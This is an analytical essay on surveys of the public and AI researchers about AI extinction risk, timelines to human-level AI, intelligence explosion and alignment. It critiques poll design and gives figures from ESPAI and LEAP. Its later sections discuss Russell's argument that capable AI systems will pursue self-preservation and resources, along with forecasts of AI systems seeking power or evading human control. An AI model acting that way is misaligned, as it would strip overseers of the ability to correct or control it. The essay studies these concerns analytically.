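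Other features of the question probably also contributed. Majorities called all five predictions likely, including the hopeful one about cancer and the one about the destruction of humanity. People who answer a list of statements tend to agree with them, especially when they have no firm opinion. The list also had no "not sure" option. When Yahoo/YouGov included that option in questions about AI's overall effect on people's own lives and on humanity, 17 and 13 percent chose it, respectively. If 15 percent had chosen it here, drawn proportionally from the other answers, the share calling the destruction of humanity likely would have fallen from 53 to 45 percent, and the survey would no longer have shown that most Americans expect it.

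The first prediction also combines two claims, so someone who thinks AI will soon stop improving has to reject it despite agreeing that AI won't surpass people. Respondents who think AI will surpass people can only say so by calling a "never" statement unlikely, which 39 percent did. A reader who takes that as the share of Americans expecting superhuman AI would conclude that they are a minority, yet a 64 percent majority expected AI to match people at any intellectual task, as the second prediction says. The difference between matching and surpassing people is probably too small to explain the 25-point gap.

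Wording doesn't always matter this much. The same poll tested the wording of a question about demolishing the White House's East Wing to build a ballroom. Half the sample also read a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26 percent in both halves, and disapproval was 57 percent without the quotation and 59 percent with it. Most Americans presumably already had an opinion of Trump's building plans, while few have had reason to decide whether AI will escape human control.

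YouGov didn't attach any numbers to the word "likely," so the answers can't be converted into a single probability. If respondents mean 85 percent by "very likely," 60 by "somewhat likely," 20 by "not very likely" and 2 by "not likely at all," their answers on loss of control imply an average probability of about 50 percent. If they mean 60, 30, 5 and 0, the same answers imply about 28 percent. Nothing in the poll favors either set of numbers. The 63 percent figure is the share of respondents who called loss of control likely, not an estimate of its probability.

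Some answers suggest that people do use the word loosely. At least about 6 percent called it likely that AI will destroy humanity but did not say that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative. By the same arithmetic, at least 21 percent called destruction likely without expecting a mostly negative effect on their own lives. The second group's answers may be consistent, because "at some point in the future" could mean centuries after their deaths. A researcher who gives destruction a low probability in the next hundred years could still agree with them that it is likely at some point.

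A pollster could avoid this difficulty by defining each label as a range of probabilities, as ESPAI does for some questions: "very unlikely" is below 10 percent, "unlikely" is 10 to 40, "likely" is 60 to 90, and "very likely" is above 90. A public poll with the same labels would allow a comparison with researchers. Under those labels, a researcher with the median view of extinction would choose "very unlikely." Nobody knows how many of the 34 percent who told YouGov that AI was "somewhat likely" to destroy humanity would have chosen the same label.

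### Percentages or odds

Asking the public for numbers creates a different problem. The best-known demonstration is a survey run alongside the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent several months of 2022 estimating global risks and trying to persuade one another. The tournament's organizers asked college graduates with no special expertise for the probability of extinction. Some answered with a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X."

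According to Grace and colleagues, the two sets of answers were nearly six orders of magnitude apart, which is about the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 15 million. AI would be one of the greatest dangers facing anyone alive today at the higher figure and hardly worth mentioning at the lower one.

The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so its results don't show which one caused the difference. Readers argued about this in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One thought the format alone would have a large effect, since people see percentages in close elections and odds in lotteries. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test that would separate the two explanations, in which one group sees lightning deaths written as percentages and another sees coin flips and dice written as odds.

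Comparisons with researchers depend more on whether the answer format affects specialists as much as the public. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new format cut an expert's estimate by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million, a 2 percent risk would become 1 in 50,000.

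AI Impacts doubts that the problem affects ESPAI much. A researcher who means 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5 percent, and it is unlikely that all of them were trying to express tiny numbers. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more time to compare it with other rare events, give slightly higher figures than the rest. AI Impacts also knows of only one case in which the effect has appeared.

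These points rule out the idea that researchers are rounding up. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that many researchers have no number in mind until they fill in the form. If so, they might write 5 in a percentage box but give a very different risk in a "1 in X" box. People who have thought about the subject give higher figures, but this doesn't settle the question, because they may have thought about it because they were worried. AI Impacts could test this by giving the odds format to a random group in its next survey. Until someone does, the public's percentage estimates of extinction risk mean very little, and the researchers' 5 percent deserves more trust, but not complete trust.

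### Assumptions built into the question

Some critics think ESPAI's questions assume too much. Dietterich, one of the researchers who declined the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that some questions require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thinks almost any answer to such a question can support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist.

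Dietterich is right that the question on the long-run impact of HLMI assumes HLMI will exist. On that question, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The three extinction questions don't make this assumption. They ask about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems," so a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. If the assumption were inflating the results, the figures for these questions should be lower, but they were higher, between 41 and 51 percent. This doesn't support the idea that assuming HLMI created the alarm. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the long-run question required researchers to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which may have reduced the share they gave to the worst.

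Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. The only version of the question that names a mechanism, loss of control, produced the highest figure, so more detail would not necessarily lower the estimates, but it would make them easier to interpret. AI Impacts acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction and how much to severe disempowerment, and it suspects that the share for literal extinction is low.

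Dietterich also argues that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea. Katja Grace answers that at least one survey should measure whether researchers share the worry. Half of the 2023 respondents rated dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Comparing their later answers with those of the other half would directly test whether mentioning extinction early makes people more worried.

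A survey can also mislead when its author asks about one thing to learn about another. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. The question was about timing, but MIT Technology Review published his article under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

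Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell rightly replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2050 and feared it would have ticked "more than 25 years," and Etzioni would have counted that fellow as unworried. The option was also far too wide, since it grouped people who expected superintelligence in 30 years with people who expected it in 300. In the same year, the researchers in the first ESPAI gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061, which would also have fallen under that option. The poll is decent evidence that few of the fellows who replied expected superintelligence soon, but it provides no evidence about whether they considered it a threat.

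LEAP's organizers made a subtler mistake of the same kind and later corrected it. They first reported that the experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Panelists had been asked what percentage of LEAP's panel would, at the end of 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert should answer 23 if they think rapid progress has a 23 percent chance and that everyone would recognize it if it happened, but also if they are sure progress will be moderate and expect 23 percent of the panel to disagree. The corrected figure is a forecast of the panel's future opinions and can't be used as the probability of rapid progress, although newspapers and later surveys may well go on using it that way.

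### Concern, severity and comparison

Many polls ask people how concerned they are instead of asking for a probability. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth." Nineteen percent said they were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. People can be concerned about an outcome because they think it is likely or because it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent might reasonably answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be so bad. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their questions about how much concern various AI scenarios deserve.

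Two other questions came before the one about extinction. In one of them, respondents read that a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development because of "profound risks to society and humanity," and 69 percent supported the pause. Respondents had therefore just read this warning when they were asked how much they worried about extinction.

YouGov soon ran a follow-up poll that listed AI beside other possible causes of extinction. Nearly half of Americans were again concerned about AI, so the questions that preceded it in the first poll don't fully explain that result. But at least four other causes worried more people. AI therefore looks like one of several threats that Americans worry about when a pollster brings them up, rather than one that stands out in the public's mind.

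The severity of the outcome described in a question probably affects the answers too. Grace and colleagues compare their result on jobs with three public polls from 2023. In a Gallup poll, 75 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, 68 percent considered mass unemployment an important concern, and in a YouGov poll, 50 percent said the same about the replacement of jobs. Among researchers, 47 percent thought that a future in which near-full automation leaves most people "economically powerless" warranted substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues suggest that there is less agreement on harsher scenarios because they seem less likely.

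That explains the two ends of the list but not the middle, where "mass unemployment" drew more concern than the milder "replacement of jobs." Gallup also asked what people expected, while the others asked about concern. Because the questions differed so much, we can't conclude from the 28-point gap between Gallup's public and the researchers that the public is more worried about work. On misinformation, where the questions were more alike, roughly 80 percent or more of each group was concerned.

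### Polls paid for by campaign groups

Many of the polls that politicians quote are commissioned by organizations that want stricter rules for AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, reports that 73 percent of American adults support "slow, heavily regulated" development and that 64 percent want an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. The AI Policy Institute, another American advocacy group, has published many such polls. In one from 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

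The sponsor chooses what to ask and which results to publicize. Its interest doesn't make these figures false. Professional pollsters usually collect the answers, and their reputations depend on not inventing them. A pause "until the technology is proven to be safe" is hard to oppose, because opposing it sounds like support for unsafe technology. An industry group could ask about a pause "even if China continues" and would probably find less support. If the same adults answered both of the Future of Life Institute's questions, at least 37 percent of them supported both an immediate pause and slow development. Those views are compatible if development pauses first and goes slowly afterward, but it seems more likely that many people were endorsing caution in whatever form the pollster offered it.

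The institute also asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI, and they gave the highest ratings to those involving extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power. Because the question covered only reasons against development, the ratings don't show whether people find these reasons stronger than arguments in favor, such as cures for diseases.

The AI Policy Institute's question is better in this respect because it gave voters a choice of two directions, and wording alone can't easily explain a margin of 72 to 8. Polls by organizations that don't campaign on AI also support the general finding that most Americans want AI to develop cautiously. In April 2025, for example, Quinnipiac University found that 69 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Sponsored polls are much less useful for estimating exact percentages or learning what people believe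 about alignment and control, since a person can want caution without having a view on either.

ESPAI's funding has raised the same suspicion. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. Readers have to take the first point on trust, but they can check the questions because Grace and colleagues have published the full questionnaire and the anonymized answers, including the question versions that produced conflicting results.

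## Whether and when AI will surpass human intelligence

Surveys ask separately whether AI will surpass human intelligence, when it will, and by how much. A person can be sure that it will happen without being able to say in which decade, or can expect machines to catch up soon but never get far ahead. The gap between the public's answers and the researchers' varies across these questions.

### Whether it will ever happen

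Few AI researchers rule out machines that can match human intelligence. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 3.9 percent of the 103 researchers said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't be built, and 22.3 percent said that it already exists, according to Playtech. Doubt is probably more common about AI that surpasses people. In Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, a quarter of the 80 fellows who replied said that superintelligence would never arrive, though that was ten years earlier.

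YouGov put the most direct question to the public in April 2023, when it asked Americans how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people." The question set no date and left "more intelligent" undefined. Someone thinking of general knowledge could say that chatbots are already more intelligent than people, while someone thinking of common sense could say that they are nowhere close.

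YouGov has also asked a question about robots twice a year since January 2021. Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026) covers 11 waves up to December 2025, each with between 1,001 and 1,085 American adults. Respondents choose the statement they agree with most: that most robots are already more intelligent than people, that robots will be able to become more intelligent than people, that they never will, "none of these," or "don't know." The question is better designed than the Yahoo/YouGov poll's because "never" is a separate answer and people without an opinion can say so. Four of the waves took place before the launch of ChatGPT, so the series can show whether chatbots changed people's minds, but only if the change is larger than about four points, because smaller differences between two samples of this size could easily be chance.

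The tracker's weakness is the word "robots," which suggests a machine with a body, such as a factory arm or a vacuum cleaner. Someone who expects software to outthink people may not expect such machines to. Nobody has asked AI researchers either YouGov question, so neither can show whether researchers or the public are more doubtful.

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, about a third of Americans called it unlikely that AI will ever be able to do any intellectual task a human can. In the Cybernews poll, 3.9 percent called it impossible. The comparison is rough, because "unlikely" is a weaker answer than "impossible" and the Yahoo/YouGov poll found contradictory majorities, but the gap is so large that the public is probably the more doubtful group.

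### The researchers' dates since 2016

ESPAI is the best source on when researchers expect machines to surpass people, because AI Impacts has asked in every wave about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), its term for machines that beat human workers at every task. The table gives the year by which researchers as a group expect a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

| ESPAI wave | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time |
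|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

(The 2022 date was 2059 when AI Impacts first published it, and 2060 in the later journal article by Grace and colleagues. Nothing depends on the difference.)

The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 waves and another five years earlier in the next fourteen months. Portfolio, which reports the 2024 result, correctly says that the wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years earlier.

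Chance can't plausibly explain the jump between 2022 and 2023. Among researchers who named years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that a difference that large would appear about once in 10,000 tries if opinion had not changed. It is less clear what changed researchers' minds. Their forecasts for the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The share who said progress in their own field had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first rose only slightly, from 56 percent in 2022 to 60 percent in 2023.

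The most obvious possible explanation for the change is ChatGPT, which launched between the two waves. A single program that could write code, essays and songs may have made "every task" seem less remote without changing estimates for individual tasks such as laundry. Two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI also appeared in those months, and the survey can't separate their influence from ChatGPT's.

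The 50 percent date also doesn't show how spread out the forecast is. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each researcher's answers and combining the curves require judgment calls. Different choices could give different dates, but the choices matter less for the trend as long as AI Impacts makes the same ones in each wave.

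The 2024 figure needs more caution than the 2023 one. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10 percent, down from 15 percent the year before. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses. AI Impacts also believes the sample includes few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. If these people expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the estimate of 2042 is later than the field as a whole would give.

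The figure is also old, from December 2024. If the predicted date had kept moving at the same rate, it would now be about 2034. No one has run a survey of comparable size to check this.

Over a longer period, experts' dates haven't moved steadily closer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050. That is close to the latest ESPAI date and well before the 2016 one. But the poll's definition was easier to meet than ESPAI's, requiring only that machines do most professions as well as a typical human, and its experts came from different groups, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers lost confidence between 2013 and 2016.

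### Two very different dates for AGI

The most recent surveys ask about AGI instead of HLMI, and their results are about twenty years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the LEAP wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the human labor. (A footnote in the same article gives a different standard, "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.)

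The institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 percent among both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked in what year this would happen, if it happens at all. The median expert said 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

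The median of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees by 2100, so newspapers can easily misreport it as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. If an expert thinks the panel has an 80 percent chance of agreeing by 2100, with half of that chance falling by 2050, the expert's probability of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent. It would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

The event in the AGI question is also a vote, which could come some time after the technology. Still, the question is better worded than LEAP's question about rapid progress by 2030, because it asks for an actual probability of a definite event. The Forecasting Research Institute had to restate the results of the rapid-progress question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

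Five months later, the researchers Cybernews surveyed gave much earlier dates. Besides the 22.3 percent who said AGI exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five. In total, two-thirds thought AGI was already here or would arrive by about 2031. Cybernews only required a system to match a well-trained person, which is far easier than beating the top tenth of professionals in every occupation. This difference in definition probably explains much of the gap. The sample was also small, and people with strong views about AI may have been more willing to answer a news site.

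Of the same researchers, 52.4 percent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18 percent must therefore have said both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI exists or will exist within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

Stricter definitions don't always produce later dates, though, and who answers can matter as much as where the threshold lies. HLMI is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in two respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Anyone who accepts both definitions should therefore expect AGI first. Yet ESPAI's researchers put HLMI at 2042, while LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050 or later. The need for a panel majority may add some years, and LEAP's experts, most of whom are not computer scientists, may expect slower progress.

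### How far beyond people, and how fast

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, by definition, once machines are better than people at everything. AI Impacts then asks how much better they will become. Many people who expect a rapid rise base that view on an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems make the next improvements faster.

ESPAI respondents read a short version of this argument, which says that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress, including progress in AI, will speed up and could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the argument an "even chance" (41 to 60 percent) of being broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers were divided in the first wave, in 2016, when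 12 percent thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely.

AI Impacts also asked about the outcome itself, at two dates. The table shows the median answers from 2023.

| What researchers judged | 2 years after HLMI | 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress has sped up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
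| AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

These answers about what would follow HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although researchers moved their forecast for its arrival 14 years earlier. Only the last answer was different in 2016, at 50 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility "substantial credence."

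The 20 percent in the table can be reconciled with an even chance that the argument is correct, though it looks low by comparison. The argument allows five years for the loop to work, while the table's question allows only two. The argument also applies only if AI systems actually do most research, whereas HLMI is defined by what machines could do, so companies and laboratories might still be installing them two years after HLMI arrives.

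In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi suspects that the researchers have not thought their answers through, because they put decades between HLMI and the automation of all occupations. He asks whether they expect AI to do AI research better and more cheaply than humans for two generations while the world stays normal. The same objection applies to the 60 percent in the table. If machines have been doing AI research for thirty years, a 40 percent chance that they are still not vastly better than people seems high.

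The wording may explain part of it. The question covers "all professions," and some leave little room to be vastly better than a competent human. A machine can outperform a cashier, for example, but perhaps not by much. A researcher could expect AI to be far ahead of people in mathematics, medicine and engineering and still give a moderate answer. Researchers may also expect progress to run into limits that intelligence alone can't remove, such as the time it takes to build factories or run clinical trials.

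In the 2023 survey, researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 at 50 percent and the chance of vastly superhuman AI thirty years after HLMI at 60 percent. Together, these answers imply at least a 30 percent chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2077, and somewhat more after counting cases in which HLMI arrives after 2047 but AI then improves quickly. The same calculation gives at least 5 percent by 2049. These figures are approximate because the calculation mixes a group average with a median. A decade earlier, the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed similarly expected superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI.

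In the Cybernews poll, 26.2 percent of researchers said that AI can already improve itself with little human help, and another 21.4 percent expected this within two years. Since 5.9 percent thought that superintelligence already exists, at least a fifth of the sample believed that AI can improve itself but has not yet become superintelligent. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent thought superintelligence needs a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. Most of these researchers, then, did not think that self-improvement alone guarantees superintelligence.

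### In 2018 the public expected it sooner

In June 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist by various years. The median answer for 2028 was 54 percent. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 percent chance by 2061, more than thirty years later than the public.

Part of that gap could come from Zhang and Dafoe's lower threshold, which only required machines to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) makes it possible to check this with a different survey, in which 296 researchers made forecasts in 2019. All had presented work at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and some had answered the 2016 ESPAI. They forecast when machines would collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each one. Their combined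 forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2060.

This comparison is much fairer because the two surveys took place about a year apart and used nearly the same threshold, but their dates still differ by more than thirty years. The researchers' threshold is somewhat harder to meet, since it compares AI with the median person paid to do a task, such as a lawyer drafting contracts, rather than with the median human. But researchers' dates changed by only a year between ESPAI's strict definition and this looser one, so loosening it slightly more is unlikely to account for three decades.

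The answer format doesn't explain the gap either. Zhang and Dafoe used fixed years, the format that produces later dates among researchers, so a closer match would probably have widened the gap. The researchers' nationality might matter a little, but the Americans among them tend to give later dates, so counting only Americans would also widen it. In 2018, therefore, the American public seems to have expected human-level machines to arrive decades sooner than AI researchers did.

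### In 2026 the public expects slower progress

In its April and May 2026 wave, LEAP asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions during the same three weeks. Two of the questions use a measure from METR, a research organization that tests the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The table also includes a question about Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

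| LEAP forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year AI completes eight-hour tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Average expected level of AI on Silver's scale in 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

The public gave the lowest or latest answer to each question. Its answers about the near future were close to those of the other groups, but its date for eight-hour tasks was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

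An eight-hour task is a day's work for a programmer, so an AI system could pass this test without surpassing anyone. The question is useful because it was worded the same way for all three groups and shows how people reason about progress. When the survey opened, the longest task at this success rate was 1.5 hours. All three groups expected that to double, or slightly more than double, in the eight months to the end of the year. At the same pace, AI would reach eight hours about one year later. The superforecasters expected this in 2028, the experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Each group either expected a slowdown, a drastic one in the public's case, or answered the two questions without comparing them. The second explanation seems more likely for people who had probably never heard of METR's measure.

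Answers on Silver's scale suggest that the public has also changed its mind less. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters who answered both times, and by 0.07 among the public. The scale measures AI's importance, not its intelligence, but AI would probably have to surpass people to reach level 10. Experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching that level by 2040.

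The pattern holds for most of LEAP's other questions. Portfolio notes that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts. For instance, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10 percent. LEAP's public participants are unusually engaged, so the gap between experts and ordinary Americans may be wider.

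### Why the direction reversed

The public's forecasts were much earlier than the researchers' in 2018 but later than the experts' in 2026. Researchers' changing views can't fully explain this reversal. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50 percent chance moved from 2061 to 2042, which is still well after the 2028 date the public gave in 2018.

The type of question is a better explanation. Zhang and Dafoe described a sweeping change in a sentence or two and gave respondents nothing to compare it with. People who know little about the field could imagine such a change arriving at almost any time, and films and headlines suggest it is near. LEAP asked about a specific test and reported the current score. Respondents who learn that AI manages 1.5 hours today may reasonably think eight hours is a long way off, unless they know how quickly the score has been rising. On this account, the public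 expects superhuman AI early when the threshold is broad and vague, but expects slow progress when it is concrete.

The two surveys define AI's success differently, but that may not be the only reason their results differ. They were also conducted eight years apart, with different samples. Americans may have become more skeptical after using chatbots that make obvious mistakes, or LEAP's regular forecasters may be more cautious than YouGov's volunteers.

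LEAP's AGI question could help settle this, since it sets a broad threshold and was asked in the same wave as the question on eight-hour tasks. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives AGI dates only for experts and superforecasters, not the public. If the public's date is well before 2050, the same people expect AI to reach broad superiority earlier than the experts do, but to complete eight-hour software tasks later, and the type of question must explain the difference. A date after 2050 would instead suggest that opinion has changed since 2018 or that the samples differ.

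## Whether AI systems will have aims that match human values

Alignment is hard to ask about directly, so AI Impacts uses indirect questions in ESPAI. It asks researchers what they think of a summarized argument, how likely future systems are to have each of several traits, and how much concern various things that could go wrong deserve.

None of these questions had researchers estimate the probability that advanced AI will have the wrong aims, so readers have to infer what researchers expect from their answers to related questions.

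### Russell's argument

The argument comes from a 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. In the summary that ESPAI respondents read, the danger is that AI will become very good at making decisions, not that it will become conscious. An AI system tries to make decisions that score highly on a utility function, a formula that rates outcomes. The formula may leave out things people value, because human values are hard to pin down. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

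Russell adds that when a system's formula mentions only some of the features it can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the formula doesn't penalize this. For example, a delivery company might tell a scheduling program to minimize travel time and fuel. The formula doesn't mention the drivers' rest, so the program shortens their breaks whenever that saves time, until they have none left. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

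AI Impacts then asks whether the argument points at an important problem. It also asks how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is, compared with other problems in AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of about 1,300 researchers, grouped here into high, middle and low.

| Question | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 54% (very important, or among the most important in the field) | 32% (moderately important) | 14% (not important, or not a real problem) |
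| How valuable is work on it today? | 31% (more or much more valuable) | 39% (as valuable) | 30% (less or much less valuable) |
| How hard is it? | 57% (harder or much harder) | 30% (as hard) | 13% (easier or much easier) |

The 54 percent in the first row consists of the 41 percent who called the problem very important and the 13 percent who put it among the most important in the field. Only 5 percent said it wasn't a real problem.

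Most researchers thought the problem very important and unusually hard, but the second row shows that they split almost evenly on whether it deserves more work today than other problems do. One reaction in the LessWrong discussion *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* is that it "seems crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. Another is that a problem's importance depends on whether anyone has a reasonable way to attack it, rather than on its consequences. A researcher who accepts the second view could find Russell's argument alarming and still think that a doctoral student's time is better spent on something else. Timing may also matter, since the same survey's forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not reach a 50% chance until 2047.

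The 54 percent is the share of respondents who consider the problem very important, not the share who expect it to cause harm. Aircraft engineers, for example, consider metal fatigue a very important problem but don't expect it to break up the plane on any given flight.

The question may also have inflated the importance ratings, because respondents read a well-written argument by a famous colleague and no reply to it. Some may not have seen the idea before, since Field found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. AI Impacts could measure the effect by also giving a random half of its next sample a short rebuttal.

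### What changed after 2016

According to Grace and colleagues, researchers in 2022 and 2023 rated Russell's problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than researchers had in 2016. The share who said society should prioritize AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022, then to 70 percent in 2023. Portfolio gives 72 percent for the 2024 wave.

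Nearly all of the increase in support for safety research therefore came before the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The 2016 and 2022 samples for this question were small, at 167 and 263 people, but chance would very rarely produce a 19-point difference between groups of that size. The two-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be due to chance. The forecasts for HLMI barely moved until 2022 and then moved much earlier. The growth in support before 2022 therefore can't have come from a belief that HLMI was getting closer, and whatever later made researchers expect HLMI sooner did not noticeably increase their support for safety research.

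Most of the added support came from researchers who chose "much more". AI Impacts notes that a third of researchers chose that answer in both 2022 and 2023, more than twice the share in 2016. Since 34 percent chose it in 2023, the 2016 share must have been below 17 percent, which means that at least 32 percent chose plain "more" that year. In 2023, 36 percent chose plain "more", a rise of at most four points.

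Individual researchers may have changed their minds less than these figures suggest. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so many of them had probably not been in the field in 2016. Newcomers who had heard about safety as students could account for the whole increase, even if no one already in the field changed their mind. AI Impacts surveys a new group of authors each time, so comparing the groups can't show how much of the increase came from newcomers and how much from researchers changing their minds.

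The question also measures support for caution in general, of which support for alignment research is only a part. Its examples of safety research include policy work on how to spread AI's benefits, and in 2023 half the respondents also saw an example about biased models. The extra example made no difference to the answers. Still, someone who wants more work on discrimination in hiring software would answer "more" even if they had no interest in Russell's argument.

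### What researchers expect AI systems to be like

The question about traits comes closer to a forecast. In 2023, AI Impacts asked between 649 and 667 researchers how likely at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 were to have each of 11 traits, concerning matters such as trustworthiness, predictability, self-direction and whether users can trick a system into breaking its rules.

The median answer was an even chance or higher for ten of the traits. The exception was "take actions to attain power," which the median researcher thought less likely than not. Grace and colleagues note that this is arguably the most sinister trait on the list, because a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on it. They also stress that opinions varied widely, with no more than 55 percent of researchers choosing "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

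The result on power is somewhat reassuring, though "less likely than not" could still mean a chance close to 40 percent. It is more reassuring because the question was about "at least some" systems, so a single power-seeking system would make the answer yes. Suppose there are 20 leading systems in 2043 and each independently has a 5 percent chance of seeking power. The chance that at least one does is 64 percent. For that chance to stay below 40 percent, each system's chance would have to be under about 2.5 percent. Real systems resemble one another, so they wouldn't be independent, and probably few respondents did this calculation. But a researcher who expected power-seeking to be common would hardly have said that even some systems were unlikely to seek power.

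This answer can be consistent with support for Russell's argument, even though he claims that *any* sufficiently capable system will try to acquire resources. In 2023 researchers as a group gave HLMI less than an even chance of existing by 2043, so someone could accept the whole argument but doubt that systems will be "sufficiently capable" by then. Others may accept the first half, that people will specify the wrong goals, and reject the second, about self-preservation and resources. ESPAI respondents judged the argument only as a whole, so the results can't show how many researchers hold each view.

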